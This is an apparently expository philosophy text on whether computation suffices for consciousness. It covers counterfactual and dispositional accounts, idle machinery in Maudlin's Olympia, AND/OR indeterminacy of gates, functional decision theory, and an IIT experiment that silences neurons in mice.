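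An object can have a disposition when the matching counterfactual is false, and lack it when the counterfactual is true. Such cases are counterexamples to the simple analysis of dispositions, which *Teleological Dispositions* sets out: *x* is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if *x* would do M if C were the case. On this analysis, a vase is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it.

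A glass wrapped in thick packing would not break if we dropped it, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say that the packing masks the glass's fragility. In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn describes a mask as something that interrupts the chain of causes that would normally make the disposition show itself, and argues that nobody has yet given a successful general account of masks.

In other cases, the trigger itself would change which dispositions the object has. Philosophers call the source of such a change a fink. Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, distinguishes finks, which destroy the structure behind a disposition when something triggers it, from "antidotes", which interfere with the events between the trigger and its usual result. A fink can also give an object a disposition it lacked. In an example from C. B. Martin, a wire is dead, but current would flow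 if a conductor touched it, because a device would make the wire live at that moment.

Olympia's arm resembles the dead wire. The right things would happen if a trough were empty, but only because another machine would take over. The arm itself has no disposition to respond to the water, so on a dispositional theory it is not running the toothache program, with or without the copies of Klara.

Maudlin made two small changes to Olympia. In one, he added a second block, a thin piece of metal hanging between the gear teeth of each copy. This block works like packing, because the copy's gears are still disposed to turn but the metal would get in the way. In the other, the chains rust and lose their own strength, so the disposition to pull out the wooden blocks disappears. Maudlin could treat the two changes alike because both make the same counterfactuals false. On a dispositional theory the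 two changes differ, but neither need remove a toothache, because neither changes the arm's dispositions.

Masking is more useful when the machine does compute. Suppose a metal plate placed beside the lever machine would jam the mechanism behind the 0 button if anyone pressed it. The mechanism has not changed, so we can say that the machine still implements the odd/even table, just as a glass in packing is still fragile. This also supports Mallah's treatment of the computer in a "straightjacket", where an outside monitor would interrupt the computer's dispositions but does not remove them. Muhlestein's projector similarly masks each cell's disposition to leave its neighbours' detectors dark when its own light is off.

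But this only works if the obstacle is outside the system. If the manufacturer builds the metal plate into the lever machine, it seems more accurate to say that the machine cannot handle 0s. Similarly, a glass with a tough lining bonded to it may not be fragile. We need to know where the computing system ends before we can say whether something masks its dispositions or changes them.

### Programs that run on only some inputs

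Cutting the 0 wire destroys a disposition rather than masking it. Klein can allow for this because, on his theory, a system can implement a program running on some inputs but not others. The lever machine with the cut wire implements the odd/even table for series that contain only 1s, so the intact and cut machines can carry out the same computation on 1, 1, 1. If that computation were enough for a toothache, both would have one, and cutting the wire would only reduce what the machine can do on other occasions.

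Bartlett (2012) argues in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience* that this attempt to save computationalism fails. He thinks computationalists still cannot deny that rocks and pails of water compute without giving up the idea that experience depends on physical activity.

Allowing programs to run on fewer inputs could mean that rocks again count as running them. If a program can run on only some inputs, perhaps it can run on only one. When every input is a 1, the odd/even table reduces to two transitions, from S1 to S2 and from S2 to S1. Putnam's clock can match those, and it is intrinsically disposed to move from one state to the next.

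The best answer is to look for counterfactuals among the machine's internal parts. We can return to the two-bit counter and suppose that nobody ever presses 0. In one version, a linkage connects the two levers, so that the low lever's position determines whether the high lever flips. In another, a rotating drum moves each lever to a position fixed in advance for each press. The last two rows of this table show what happens if someone pushes the low lever back to 0 after the first press:

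| Version | After press 1 | After press 2 | After press 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked levers | [0, 1] | [1, 0] | [1, 1] |
| Drum | [0, 1] | [1, 0] | [1, 1] |
| Linked levers, with the push | [0, 0] | [0, 1] | [1, 0] |
| Drum, with the push | [0, 0] | [1, 0] | [1, 1] |

The two versions go through the same states until somebody interferes. After the push, the linked levers continue counting from their new position, but the drum returns to its schedule. This difference depends on the levers and the linkage, which are all active during the three presses, and not on anything connected to the 0 button.

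So someone who holds the middle position can require counterfactuals about the working parts without requiring them about inputs that only idle machinery could handle. That would exclude the drum, and an unused wire would make no difference to a toothache.

### Parts that do the work

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) develop a theory along these lines to answer the objection that a simulated brain could no more be conscious than simulated water could be wet. They require the states of a computation to be real distinctions within the physical system, not groupings an observer has chosen. They also require interventions on the system to have the right effects inside it, not only on its outputs.

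They make this precise by recording what *would* happen to a system in each state. Take a state *x*, an intervention *a*, a future series of inputs ω, and a set *J* of internal or external variables that we could measure together. The function

Tr<sup>*J*</sup>(*x*, *a*, ω)

gives the series of values that those variables would have. Two states count as the same only if these series agree for every allowed choice of *a*, ω and *J*. Two systems have the same organisation if we can pair up their states, inputs, interventions and measurements one to one, so that all the transitions and responses match. Kanai and Ma do not claim to show that consciousness depends on this organisation. They argue that *if* it does, a simulation with the same organisation as a conscious brain is conscious too.

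Their example has two internal variables, *x* and *y*, and an input *u*, each of which is 0 or 1. At each step,

*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *y*<sub>*t*</sub>  and  *y*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *x*<sub>*t*</sub> ⊕ *u*<sub>*t*</sub>.

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of the two values is 1. The output is the current value of *x*. Kanai and Ma compare four ways of producing the outputs:

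- Two registers hold *x* and *y*, and the device overwrites them at each step.
- A chain of gates has separate components for *x* and *y* at every step, up to some fixed number of steps.
- A table stores the correct output for every series of inputs.
- A player repeats the outputs from one run.

The player gives the right outputs only for the inputs of the original run. Changing the inputs cannot distinguish the other three devices, as long as the run is no longer than the chain, but we can distinguish them by trying to hold *y* at 0 for the rest of the run. In the first device, holding one register affects all the later steps, while in the chain we have to hold a different component at each step. The table may have no component that corresponds to *y*. Kanai and Ma conclude that neither the chain nor an ordinary table has the same organisation as the two registers.

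The case against the chain is weaker than the case against the table. Changing *y* at a single step has the same consequences as making a matching change to one component of the chain. The two devices differ only when we hold *y* fixed over several steps. Kanai and Ma leave open whether having one lasting component matters to consciousness.

Kanai and Ma's answer to Olympia is that the parts supporting the counterfactuals must be "load-bearing", meaning that they help produce the system's current state. The register for *y* passes this test because the device reads it and writes to it at every step. Disconnected backups and idle devices fail. Kanai and Ma call Olympia's armature idle, but in Maudlin's machine the armature moves and the copies of Klara stand still, so their answer works better if we apply it to the copies.

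However, this does not seem to follow from their formal definitions. They say that an idle part fails the requirement that interventions have systematic effects. Yet if we pulled the wooden block out of one of Olympia's copies, the copy would reliably start running and stop the arm, so the copies seem to meet the requirement. They differ from active parts in that removing them makes no difference to the actual run. This is a separate condition, because it depends on what happens on one occasion, while the definitions cover how a system would respond in all its states. If we adopted it, we would have to say that a machine's relevant organisation changes between runs, since the same machine may use a part in one run and leave it idle in the next.

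The two-register example also omits the hardest cases, because both registers are active at every step. An ordinary computer, by contrast, leaves most of its memory untouched during any short period.

### Where the active part ends

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The linked counter contains an AND gate, because the high lever flips only if someone presses 1 and the low lever is already at 1. We can build a simple AND gate by putting two switches, *p* and *q*, one after the other on a wire to a lamp. A closed switch is a 1 and an open switch is a 0.

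| *p* | *q* | Lamp | If only *p* had been different | If only *q* had been different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | On | Off | Off |
| 0 | 1 | Off | On | Off |
| 1 | 0 | Off | Off | On |
| 0 | 0 | Off | Off | Off |

Suppose *p* is 0 and *q* is 1. Closing *p* would light the lamp, but opening *q* would change nothing. No current flows through *q*, and we could replace it with a plain wire without affecting the run. If *q* is therefore idle, the active part of the gate is a switch that copies *p* to the lamp, and no active part makes the device an AND gate. When both switches are open, changing either one alone makes no difference, so by this test neither input is active. A circuit with many 0s could have very few active parts.

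Removing a part to see whether it matters does not give a clear answer either, because the result depends on what we put in its place. If we take out the open switch *p* and join the ends of the wire, the lamp lights, but if we leave a gap, it stays dark.

A natural response is to count the whole gate as active whenever it receives inputs and produces an output. Mechanistic accounts of computation, which identify a system's components by their functions, might support this. But we then need a reason not to treat Olympia as one large component, since the copies of Klara also have a function, which is to take over when the water is at the wrong level. We have to divide the machine finely enough that the copies of Klara don't count as active, but not so finely that we lose the AND gate.

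The answer also depends on the gate's construction. We could make another AND gate from a set of scales that tips only under two weights, with each input of 1 adding a weight. When *p* is 0 and *q* is 1, the weight for *q* presses on the scales without tipping them. In the other gate, *q* carries no current for the same inputs, although both gates satisfy the same truth table. Computationalists usually hope to ignore such differences in construction. Kanai and Ma acknowledge the related problem that a system can have real internal distinctions at several levels of detail, and they do not say which level matters to consciousness.

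Which parts are active also depends on how long a period we consider. When someone first presses 1 on the linked counter, the low lever is at 0, so the linkage does not move the high lever. On the second press, it does. The linkage is active if we consider both presses together, but we could disconnect it during the first and reconnect it before the second without changing the run. If experience depends on which parts are active at a given time, we need to know how long that time is.

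### The branch not taken

The problem arises in an ordinary computer when a program has an "else" branch. Suppose the instruction is "if the number is odd, add one; else halve it", and the number is 7. The computer checks whether 7 is odd, then carries out the instructions for adding one. The instructions for halving stay in memory, and we can suppose the computer never reads them.

If the number had been 8, the computer would have halved it. This counterfactual depends partly on active parts, because the computer does check the number and use the result to select the next instruction. It also depends on the halving instructions, which are idle. Someone who holds the middle position can say that checking the number is part of this run but halving it is not. If somebody replaced the halving instructions with nonsense, the computer would still check whether 7 was odd and add one.

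This partly answers Bishop's argument about deleting branches from a conscious robot's program. In an ordinary computer, replacing a branch with a plain step would usually remove the check as well, so the deletion would change what the computer actually does. This illustrates the claim in *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* that systems with different counterfactuals must also differ in their actual properties. It is a better example than the earlier one, a difference in a part of memory that nothing reads, because the computer performs the check during the run.

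Bishop could leave all the checks in place and delete only the instructions that the computer never reaches. On the middle position, the robot's experience would then stay the same, as he claims. But the robot would still check its inputs at every branch, so these deletions would not turn it into a recording.

The line between active and idle parts depends on the hardware. Many processors predict which way a branch will go and start on the instructions before the check is finished. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the work. One processor might therefore start halving 7 even though the program never uses the answer, while another runs the same program without starting the halving instructions. The two would differ in which parts are active, and so perhaps in which counterfactuals their active parts support.

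Defenders of the middle position can reply that a vague boundary can still separate clear cases. The levers are clearly at work in the counter, and the stopped copies of Klara are clearly not at work in Olympia, even if there is no definite answer about *q*. This reply is reasonable if the question is only what a device computes, because we can accept that a gate is a borderline case of computing AND on a particular occasion. The reply is harder to accept for pain, because a computationalist would have to allow that it can be indeterminate whether someone has a toothache, or find a reason why experience depends on one way of dividing up the machine and not another.

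## Why one system can satisfy the counterfactuals of several computations

Even if we knew exactly which parts of a machine were active during a run, and everything those parts would have done in other circumstances, we might still be unable to say which computation the machine was carrying out. According to the last of the four positions, something other than counterfactual structure has to determine which one it was.

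### One gate, two functions

The standard example is an electronic gate with two input wires and one output wire, each at either a low or a high voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high. Engineers usually count a high voltage as 1, but nothing in the gate stops us from counting it as 0:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
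| High, low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If high means 1, the gate computes AND. If high means 0, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1.

More testing cannot settle whether the gate computes AND or OR, because the table already covers every input the gate can receive. Suppose one input is high and the other is low, so the output is low. If the low input had been high, the output would have been high too. This fits AND if high means 1, because changing a 0 to a 1 would change the answer from 0 to 1, and it fits OR if high means 0, because changing a 1 to a 0 would change the answer from 1 to 0.

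The conditions that excluded Putnam's clock do not decide between the two readings either. In both, each value corresponds to a single range of voltages, each wire occupies its own region, and the required machinery is the same.

We can find such a partner for any gate by swapping 0 and 1 throughout its truth table. If we could choose the convention for each of the three wires separately, the same gate would satisfy eight truth tables. But gates in a circuit pass their outputs to other gates, so we can reasonably require one convention for all the wires, which leaves two truth tables.

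Oron Shagrir's *Content computation and externalism* describes a slightly larger device with two gates that work on voltages from 0 to 10. One is like the gate above, and the other emits a high voltage when exactly one of its inputs is high. If high means 1, the device adds, because the two outputs together give the sum of the inputs in binary (1 + 1 gives 10). If high means 0, it doesn't add, because the inputs 0 and 0 produce 01.

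Swapping labels is only one source of the problem. Imagine a gate that distinguishes three voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. To read it as working with 0s and 1s, we have to group the middle voltage with one of the others:

| Input voltages (in either order) | Output voltage | If only high means 1 | If middle and high both mean 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
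| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, middle | Middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, low | Middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, low | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND under one grouping and OR under the other, although a higher voltage never means a lower number. This case is harder to dismiss as a matter of notation, because a high input and a middle input represent different numbers under one grouping and the same number under the other, and swapping names can't change that.

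### The robot arm

Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, distinguishes these two sources of indeterminacy and argues that facts outside the gate have to settle which function it computes. He imagines a gate, S, whose output is high if either input is high. An engineer could use it to control a robot arm in two ways:

- In one arrangement, pressure on the left or right side of the arm's grasping surface raises the voltage on the matching input, and a high output moves the arm. The arm moves if there is pressure on either side.
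- In the other arrangement, pressure lowers the voltage, and a low output moves the arm. The arm moves only if there is pressure on both sides.

S is the same physical gate in both arrangements, with the same counterfactuals, yet it seems natural to explain the arm's movements by saying that S computes OR in the first and AND in the second. Shagrir proposes that the difference lies in what its voltages represent. A high voltage represents pressure in one arrangement, and a low voltage represents it in the other.

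Shagrir's *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2020) calls this the master argument for thinking that content helps determine what a system computes. Mark Sprevak, whom Shagrir credits with an earlier version of the AND/OR example, also relies on content to resolve such cases. As Dewhurst reports, Sprevak defends what he calls the received view, that a physical process must have representational content to count as a computation at all. Sprevak requires only minimal content, so a state has to be about something, but no thinking person has to be involved. Dewhurst rejects this view because he thinks it would stop computation from being objective.

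The philosopher Frances Egan, replying to Shagrir in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, denies that content helps determine what S computes. She thinks it is enough to specify how S responds to a given voltage, which is a fact about S, and how pressure affects the voltage, which is a fact about causes. This fits her general view, which she illustrates in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* with David Marr's theory of vision. According to that theory, part of the visual system finds edges by smoothing out noise in an image and calculating how quickly the brightness changes. Egan takes this as a literal, if idealised, description of what causes what in the brain.

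Egan seems right about the arm, because anyone who knew how the wires ran could predict its movements without considering what the voltages represented. The contents Shagrir appeals to also depend on the wiring, since a high voltage represents pressure only if the wiring makes pressure raise the voltage.

But the wiring does not remove the choice of labels. In the first arrangement, the arm moves if there is pressure on the left or right, so it stays still only if there is no pressure on the left and none on the right. If we count stillness and the absence of pressure as 1, the whole arm computes AND. Shagrir argues that, in general, we can extend the indeterminacy from the gate to the entire system. We usually describe the arm in terms of pressure and movement because those interest us, and a supporter of content can say that this interest is what we need to explain.

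### Whether physics can choose

Hemmo and Shenker (2022) argue in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* that the problem belongs to physics in general. They divide a computation into its dynamics (how the system's complete physical state changes over time) and a value assignment (which groups the possible states and labels some groups 1 and others 0). As with Putnam's clock, the same dynamics fit many value assignments.

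Statistical mechanics uses similar groupings. A voltmeter and a ruler respond to different aspects of the same object, so each sorts the object's exact states into different groups. At any moment, the exact state belongs to one of the voltmeter's groups and one of the ruler's. Hemmo and Shenker say that all these groupings are equally real. People notice only some of them because human bodies are physically sensitive to only some aspects of the world.

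Hemmo and Shenker argue that using a system's surroundings to select a grouping starts a regress. A printer that prints "1" when a gate's output is high, for example, responds to the difference between high and low. But the printer's states also belong to many groupings, so something else would have to select one of those, and so on. They think physics can stop the regress only if each kind of mental state is identical with a particular kind of physical state. This would rule out having the same mental state in a different material, which is the possibility that made computationalism attractive.

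How worrying this is depends on how many computations the system really carries out. Hemmo and Shenker get infinitely many by using the simple mapping account, which the counterfactual requirement replaces. The AND/OR gate supports their more modest claim that some fairly simple systems carry out more than one computation on any of the stricter accounts. They worry that a brain would then have several minds, but this follows only if at least two of its computations are each enough for a whole mind. Examples with a few gates give us no reason to think a brain meets that condition.

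### Function within a mechanism

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account dispenses with content. Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, identifies computational states by their functional properties, which an explanation of the mechanism can specify without mentioning what the states represent. Dung and Kersten (2024), in *Implementing artificial consciousness*, summarise his three conditions:

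- The system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, so that it can break down and fail to do its job.
- The mechanism can compute at least one mathematical function.
- It works on states whose material does not matter.

The last condition excludes any process that we cannot describe without mentioning particular materials. Tucker, in *Miscomputing Individualistically*, points out that there are many ways to pull a cork from a bottle, but they all require corks and bottles. Digestion likewise requires particular chemicals, so neither process is a computation.

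How a device functions gives us a good way to decide which voltages to group together as one digit. Two voltages count as the same digit if no part of the device responds differently to them. The three-voltage gate responds differently to all three voltages, so on its own it computes a three-valued function rather than AND or OR.

It is harder to say what this gate computes when we install it in a machine whose other parts distinguish only high from everything else. Piccinini assumes that a difference can matter to what a part computes only if it also matters to what the whole machine computes. The gate would then compute AND in this machine, and could compute OR in another. Tucker sees no reason to accept this assumption, and thinks the gate goes on computing with three values wherever we install it.

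Tucker argues for this on the grounds that machines can compute the wrong function. A designer might want a component that distinguishes three voltages but build one that distinguishes only two, or damage might change what part of a brain computes. In such cases the component still computes something, but not what it should. (If the battery is flat, it computes nothing, which is a different kind of failure.) Tucker therefore holds that a component's physical make-up determines what it computes, while evolution, a designer's intentions or its role in a larger system determines what it ought to compute. If he is right, appealing to a system's purpose may tell us what the gate ought to compute rather than what it does compute.

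Function does not determine which voltage we should call 1. Some mechanists reply that there is no fact to determine. Shagrir reports that Anderson and Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024) and Klein's recent work both deny that the choice of 0s and 1s is part of the computation. On this view, the gate has one causal pattern, and "AND" and "OR" are two ways of describing it.

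This is a good answer for the gate with two voltages, but it raises a puzzle about how 0 and 1 differ. *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (2022) compares this with a puzzle about the square roots of −1. If we swap *i* and −*i* throughout algebra, every equation remains true, even though they are different numbers. The gate's two voltages are easier to tell apart, because only one of the four combinations of inputs produces a high output and the other three produce a low one. The pattern leaves open only which voltage to call "1".

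Critics of the mechanistic account have also objected that if we avoid labels by identifying a computation with exact voltages, machines that run on different voltages can't compute the same thing. An AND gate that runs on 0 to 10 volts would compute something different from one that runs on 50 to 100. Identifying a computation with the pattern of responses avoids this problem, because both gates have the same pattern.

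### Content and context

Dung and Kersten raise two objections to the claim that computing requires content. Automatic looms and digital computers execute their programs whether or not their states are about anything. And people manipulate representations when they paint pictures, which few would call computing. These objections affect Sprevak's received view more than Shagrir's argument about the arm. Content could help distinguish one computation from another without being what makes something a computation, a distinction Dung and Kersten acknowledge.

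Others leave the choice to the context in which someone asks what a system computes. *Computation in Context* supports this with an example from Gottlob Frege. If someone hands us a pile of playing cards and asks how many there are, we cannot answer until we know whether to count cards or packs, since the pile is fifty-two cards but one pack. Once we know what to count, the pile determines the number, so nobody concludes that counting is trivial or that the answer is up to us. In an earlier paper, Curtis-Trudel argued that a system likewise has exactly one computational identity relative to a fixed way of labelling its states.

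This is enough for most explanations. A laptop might take time proportional to *n*² to sort *n* numbers because it repeatedly searches for the smallest number left. A better method would take time proportional to *n* log *n*. Under the labels that programmers use, the laptop follows the slower method, which explains its speed even though another labelling exists.

Context is a much less satisfactory answer for a theory of experience, because whether Sam has a toothache cannot depend on what a scientist is interested in. A computationalist could say that every labelling is real but only some of the resulting computations produce experiences. They would then need a reason for singling out those computations, and could not appeal to context for it.

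In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (June 2026), Ma and Kanai argue that critics of computationalism confuse labels with implementation. Calling a transistor's voltage "1" is a convention, and engineers decide what counts as "high", but the device determines whether that voltage opens another gate or changes a stored value. Ma and Kanai compare this with a triangle drawn on a graph, which keeps the same angles if we swap the axes. They require anything computational that matters to consciousness to survive relabelling in the same way. As in their paper on simulated consciousness, it must also be detectable when somebody intervenes.

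Ma and Kanai separate three choices in describing a system. The first is which symbols to use for its states, and this choice is arbitrary. The second is which variables to study and which interventions to try, and experiments can show that these choices were bad. The third is the level of detail, where people have to find the level at which the system's own dynamics are organised. Ma and Kanai think that a property relevant to consciousness can only be found at this level. They mention two existing ways of finding it. One measures how well interventions on a system's present state predict its next state. The other, from integrated information theory, selects the level at which the structure of causes and effects is greatest.

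This deals well with swapped labels. A brain in which every high voltage meant 0 would have the same organisation as one in which it meant 1, so a computationalist can say that the two have the same experiences. Choosing a level of description is a bigger problem. Ma and Kanai point out that a heart is both a pump and an organ that produces hormones, and that neither description is therefore an invention. But a heart can be both things at once, whereas two levels of description might imply different experiences for the same brain. The two measures could also select different levels.

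### Simulating a process or carrying it out

A computer that runs a detailed model of a brain computes something, but philosophers disagree about whether it carries out the brain's computation or only represents it. An ordinary chip that runs a neural network raises the same question, because the network's neurons are not separate parts of the chip.

Dung and Kersten discuss a proposal by Derek Shiller (2024), who grants for the sake of argument that the right computation is enough for consciousness but thinks that ordinary computers cannot carry it out. He suggests three conditions:

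- The parts that do the computing must have a fairly direct relation to the underlying physical parts. A company's economic health does not, because it depends on laws, ownership and bank balances.
- The parts must play their roles through their own causal powers, as the chemicals in a bomb do. A book affects the world only through its readers.
- The parts must persist over time, and not merely be whatever happens to play a certain role at each moment.

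Shiller supports these conditions by imagining an enormous brain whose neurons seem to fire at random. Somebody has a spreadsheet of rules for reinterpreting the firing so that it exactly matches the activity of a human brain. The rules have no effect on the neurons. Shiller finds it hard to believe that such a brain is conscious.

Dung and Kersten agree with Shiller that carrying out a computation takes more than fitting a description, but they present him with a dilemma. If his conditions apply to all computing, they exclude laptops, which any good theory of computing should include. If the conditions apply only to the computations that matter to consciousness, they seem arbitrary, like a rule that planks make up a house in a different way from concrete. Intuitions about the enormous brain do not help, because they could equally be a reason to reject computationalism.

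Liu (2026) replied in a conference talk that this argument is hasty. A laptop can compute without carrying out every program that people say it runs. Mainstream theories require objective physical processes to have a computation's structure, and Liu argues that these theories, strictly applied, may support only the claim that the laptop carries out its chip's low-level operations. A computer running a brain model would then carry out a lot of digital arithmetic but not the brain's computation. Liu does not claim that this rules out a conscious simulation.

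Liu has found a gap in the dilemma, since showing that laptops compute *something* does not show that they carry out the model. But it is not obvious that high-level programs lack a physical basis. Suppose a chip runs a network with a thousand artificial neurons. It stores each neuron's activity as a number, multiplies that number by the strengths of the neuron's connections, and adds the results to get the activity of later neurons. It uses the same few circuits for one neuron after another. If we change a stored number, the activity of later neurons changes as the network's equations require. The network's counterfactuals are therefore true of the chip, and some of the parts that make them true are active.

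The chip lacks a separate, permanent part for each neuron. Whether it needs such parts depends on how we understand the description of the network. Rescorla discusses a similar question about virtual memory, whether a program's "memory location" has to be a fixed place in the machine. He thinks scientific practice leaves this open for most kinds of program, and that engineers can settle it by stipulation when they need to. Stipulation is harmless in designing a computer, but it can't settle whether a simulated brain is in pain.

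### Functional decision theory

Some theories of rational choice also need a fact about what an agent computes. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) holds that we should treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. This might matter in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Causal decision theorists, who count only what your act would cause, recommend taking both, because the contents are already settled.

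A functional decision theorist, by contrast, asks which output of her decision function would be best. If the predictor worked out her choice by running the same function, the function's output determines both the prediction and the choice, so she takes one box. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) calls this connection between implementations of one function "subjunctive dependence".

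In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) objects that there may be no fact about whether you and the predictor are running the same function. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same function in different notation if its meaning is reversed abroad. MacAskill thinks that the calculators are just two physical processes and that which function each one computes is a matter of interpretation. If so, functional decision theory implies that you should take one box under one interpretation of the predictor and both boxes under another, so it gives no definite advice.

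He adds that most accounts of computing allow many processes to run many algorithms at once. If part of the American economy happened to have the same structure as your decision, you would have to consider what the economy would be like if you decided differently.

A defender replied in the comments on MacAskill's post that functional decision theory is an umbrella term, and partly deliberately vague. Updateless decision theory, which is related but more definite, recommends the policy with the highest expected value according to the beliefs an agent had before receiving any information. In single-player games, this recommendation is clear without any account of logically impossible outcomes. The defender conceded that updateless decision theory does not handle multiple players or uncertainty about logic, but thought that rival theories face similar difficulties, for instance when an agent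 is a program that can prove too much about its own actions.

Defenders have also argued that the problem is not peculiar to decision theory, because anyone who thinks that suffering depends on computation already needs facts about which computations occur. This reply would not persuade someone who rejects computationalism, and it does not supply the missing facts. But a computationalist who raises MacAskill's objection faces the same problem.

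The calculators are less of a problem than they appear. If 2 + 2 had been 5, the ordinary calculator would have shown 5 and the foreign one −5, so both depend on the same sum whatever the minus sign means. Similarly, a predictor who records your choices in reverse notation still fills the box exactly when you take only one box. The counterfactual requirement also helps with the economy. To count as computing your decision function, the economy would have to respond as the function does to every input, not just resemble it on one occasion.

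MacAskill expects the problem to return for any account of when one process depends on another, and it does return for predictors who use a rough model of you. You and the model may compute the same function under a broad description but not under a detailed one, and functional decision theorists need to know which description counts. They also need to say what would be true if a function had a different output from its actual one, which is mathematically impossible. Knowing exactly which function an agent computes would not tell them this. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the theory's own proponents admit they have no satisfactory account of such claims.

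## Whether silent parts of a brain affect present experience

Most arguments about idle machinery use imaginary machines, but brains have idle parts too. At any moment, many silent neurons would have fired if the person had been looking at something else. Maudlin found it hard to believe that cutting an unused synapse could remove an experience. Integrated information theory (IIT) implies that silent neurons contribute to experience, and a group of laboratories has begun to test this in mice.

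### Silent units in integrated information theory

IIT, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects inside a system. This structure depends on both the system's mechanisms and the state they are in, according to *INTREPID*, a University of Amsterdam page about a project to test the theory. If the mechanisms change, the experience should change, even if every part stays in the same state.

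A network of two units, A and B, shows where the unrealised states come in. Each unit is either firing (1) or silent (0). At each step, A takes the value B had and B takes the value A had. We can then disable B, so that it stays silent whatever A does:

| Present state [A, B] | Next state, intact | Next state, B disabled |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| [0, 1] | [1, 0] | [1, 0] |
| [1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] |
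| [1, 1] | [1, 1] | [1, 0] |

If both units start silent, they stay silent in either network. The run uses only the first row, where the networks agree.

IIT asks how far the present state of a system narrows down its next state. In a simplified version of the theory's 2023 formulation, the amount is

p(*s*′ | *s*) × log₂ [ p(*s*′ | *s*) / p(*s*′) ].

Here p(*s*′ | *s*) is the probability that state *s*′ follows state *s*, and p(*s*′) is the average of that probability over every possible starting state. In both networks, [0, 0] always follows [0, 0]. In the intact network, only one of the four starting states leads to [0, 0], so p(*s*′) is 1/4 and the amount is 2 bits. With B disabled, two of the four lead there, so p(*s*′) is 1/2 and the amount is 1 bit. The difference comes entirely from the third row, whose starting state neither network enters.

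Under the theory, the information must also be integrated, meaning that cutting the system in two would lose some of it. To make a cut, we replace the signal from A to B with a coin toss. In the intact network, B then has an even chance of firing, so the probability of [0, 0] falls from 1 to 1/2, a loss of 1 bit. Cutting the connection from B to A loses the same amount. In the other network, replacing A's signal changes nothing, because the signal has no effect on B. A system's score in IIT depends on the cut that makes the least difference, so the intact pair scores above zero and the disabled pair scores zero. The full calculation also covers the possible causes of the present state, but this cannot raise the disabled pair's score, because the score is the lower of the results for causes and effects.

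The intact pair scores above zero although neither unit ever fires. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025) lists the possibility of rudimentary consciousness without any neural firing among the controversial implications of integrated information theory.

Theories that base experience on activity predict that disabling a silent neuron does not change experience. A neuron affects its neighbours by firing, or by staying silent when they would have responded to its firing. If it was going to stay silent anyway, the rest of the brain receives the same signals when it is disabled.

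### Disabling silent neurons in mice

Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics*, describe an experiment on this question. It is part of INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration in which supporters of rival theories agree on experiments and commit to predictions beforehand. IIT has two rivals in the project. Neurorepresentationalism, Cyriel Pennartz's theory, holds that experience arises when the brain builds a rich, multisensory representation of its surroundings. Active inference, whose leading proponent is Karl Friston, gives a central role to actions that reduce uncertainty, such as moving the eyes or shifting attention.

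The experiment concerns the experience of space, which IIT traces to grid-like networks such as those in the visual cortex, where neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. Disabling many silent neurons in the grid should therefore shrink the space an animal perceives, much as people with hemineglect lose awareness of one side of space after brain damage.

The procedure is as follows:

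1. A mouse, with its head held still, sees two small striped patches for 200 milliseconds, one on each side. It licks a left or right spout to report which side the midpoint between them is on, and gets a drop of milk if it is correct.
2. The researchers image the left primary visual cortex to find the regions that respond to the patches.
3. On at most a third of the trials, they shine red light on the rest of that area while the patches are visible. The neurons there contain a light-sensitive protein that stops them from firing. The researchers leave a margin of about a quarter of a millimetre around the responding regions.
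4. On those trials they reward a lick to either side, so that the reward does not teach the mouse a new strategy.

The left visual cortex handles the right side of the visual field. If its silent neurons contribute to the experience of space, disabling them should make the right side disappear for the mouse, including the patch there, even though the neurons that respond to that patch still work. In the most informative arrangement, the midpoint is on the right. Takahashi and colleagues give the example of a mouse that normally licks right on 70% of trials and left on 20%. If IIT is correct, it might lick right on only 35% and left on 50%, because it sees only the left patch. (On the remaining trials, it doesn't lick.)

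The researchers vary how active the unresponsive neurons are before the light reaches them, mainly by changing the background on the screen. They expect a grey background to produce the least activity, a black one slightly more, and a pattern of static noise the most. For the arrangement with the midpoint on the right, the theories predict these changes:

| Activity of the neurons to be disabled | IIT | Neurorepresentationalism | Active inference |
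|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically indistinguishable from zero | More left licks | No change | No change |
| Too low to affect connected areas measurably | More left licks | No change | No change |
| High enough to affect connected areas | More left licks | More left licks | More or fewer left licks |

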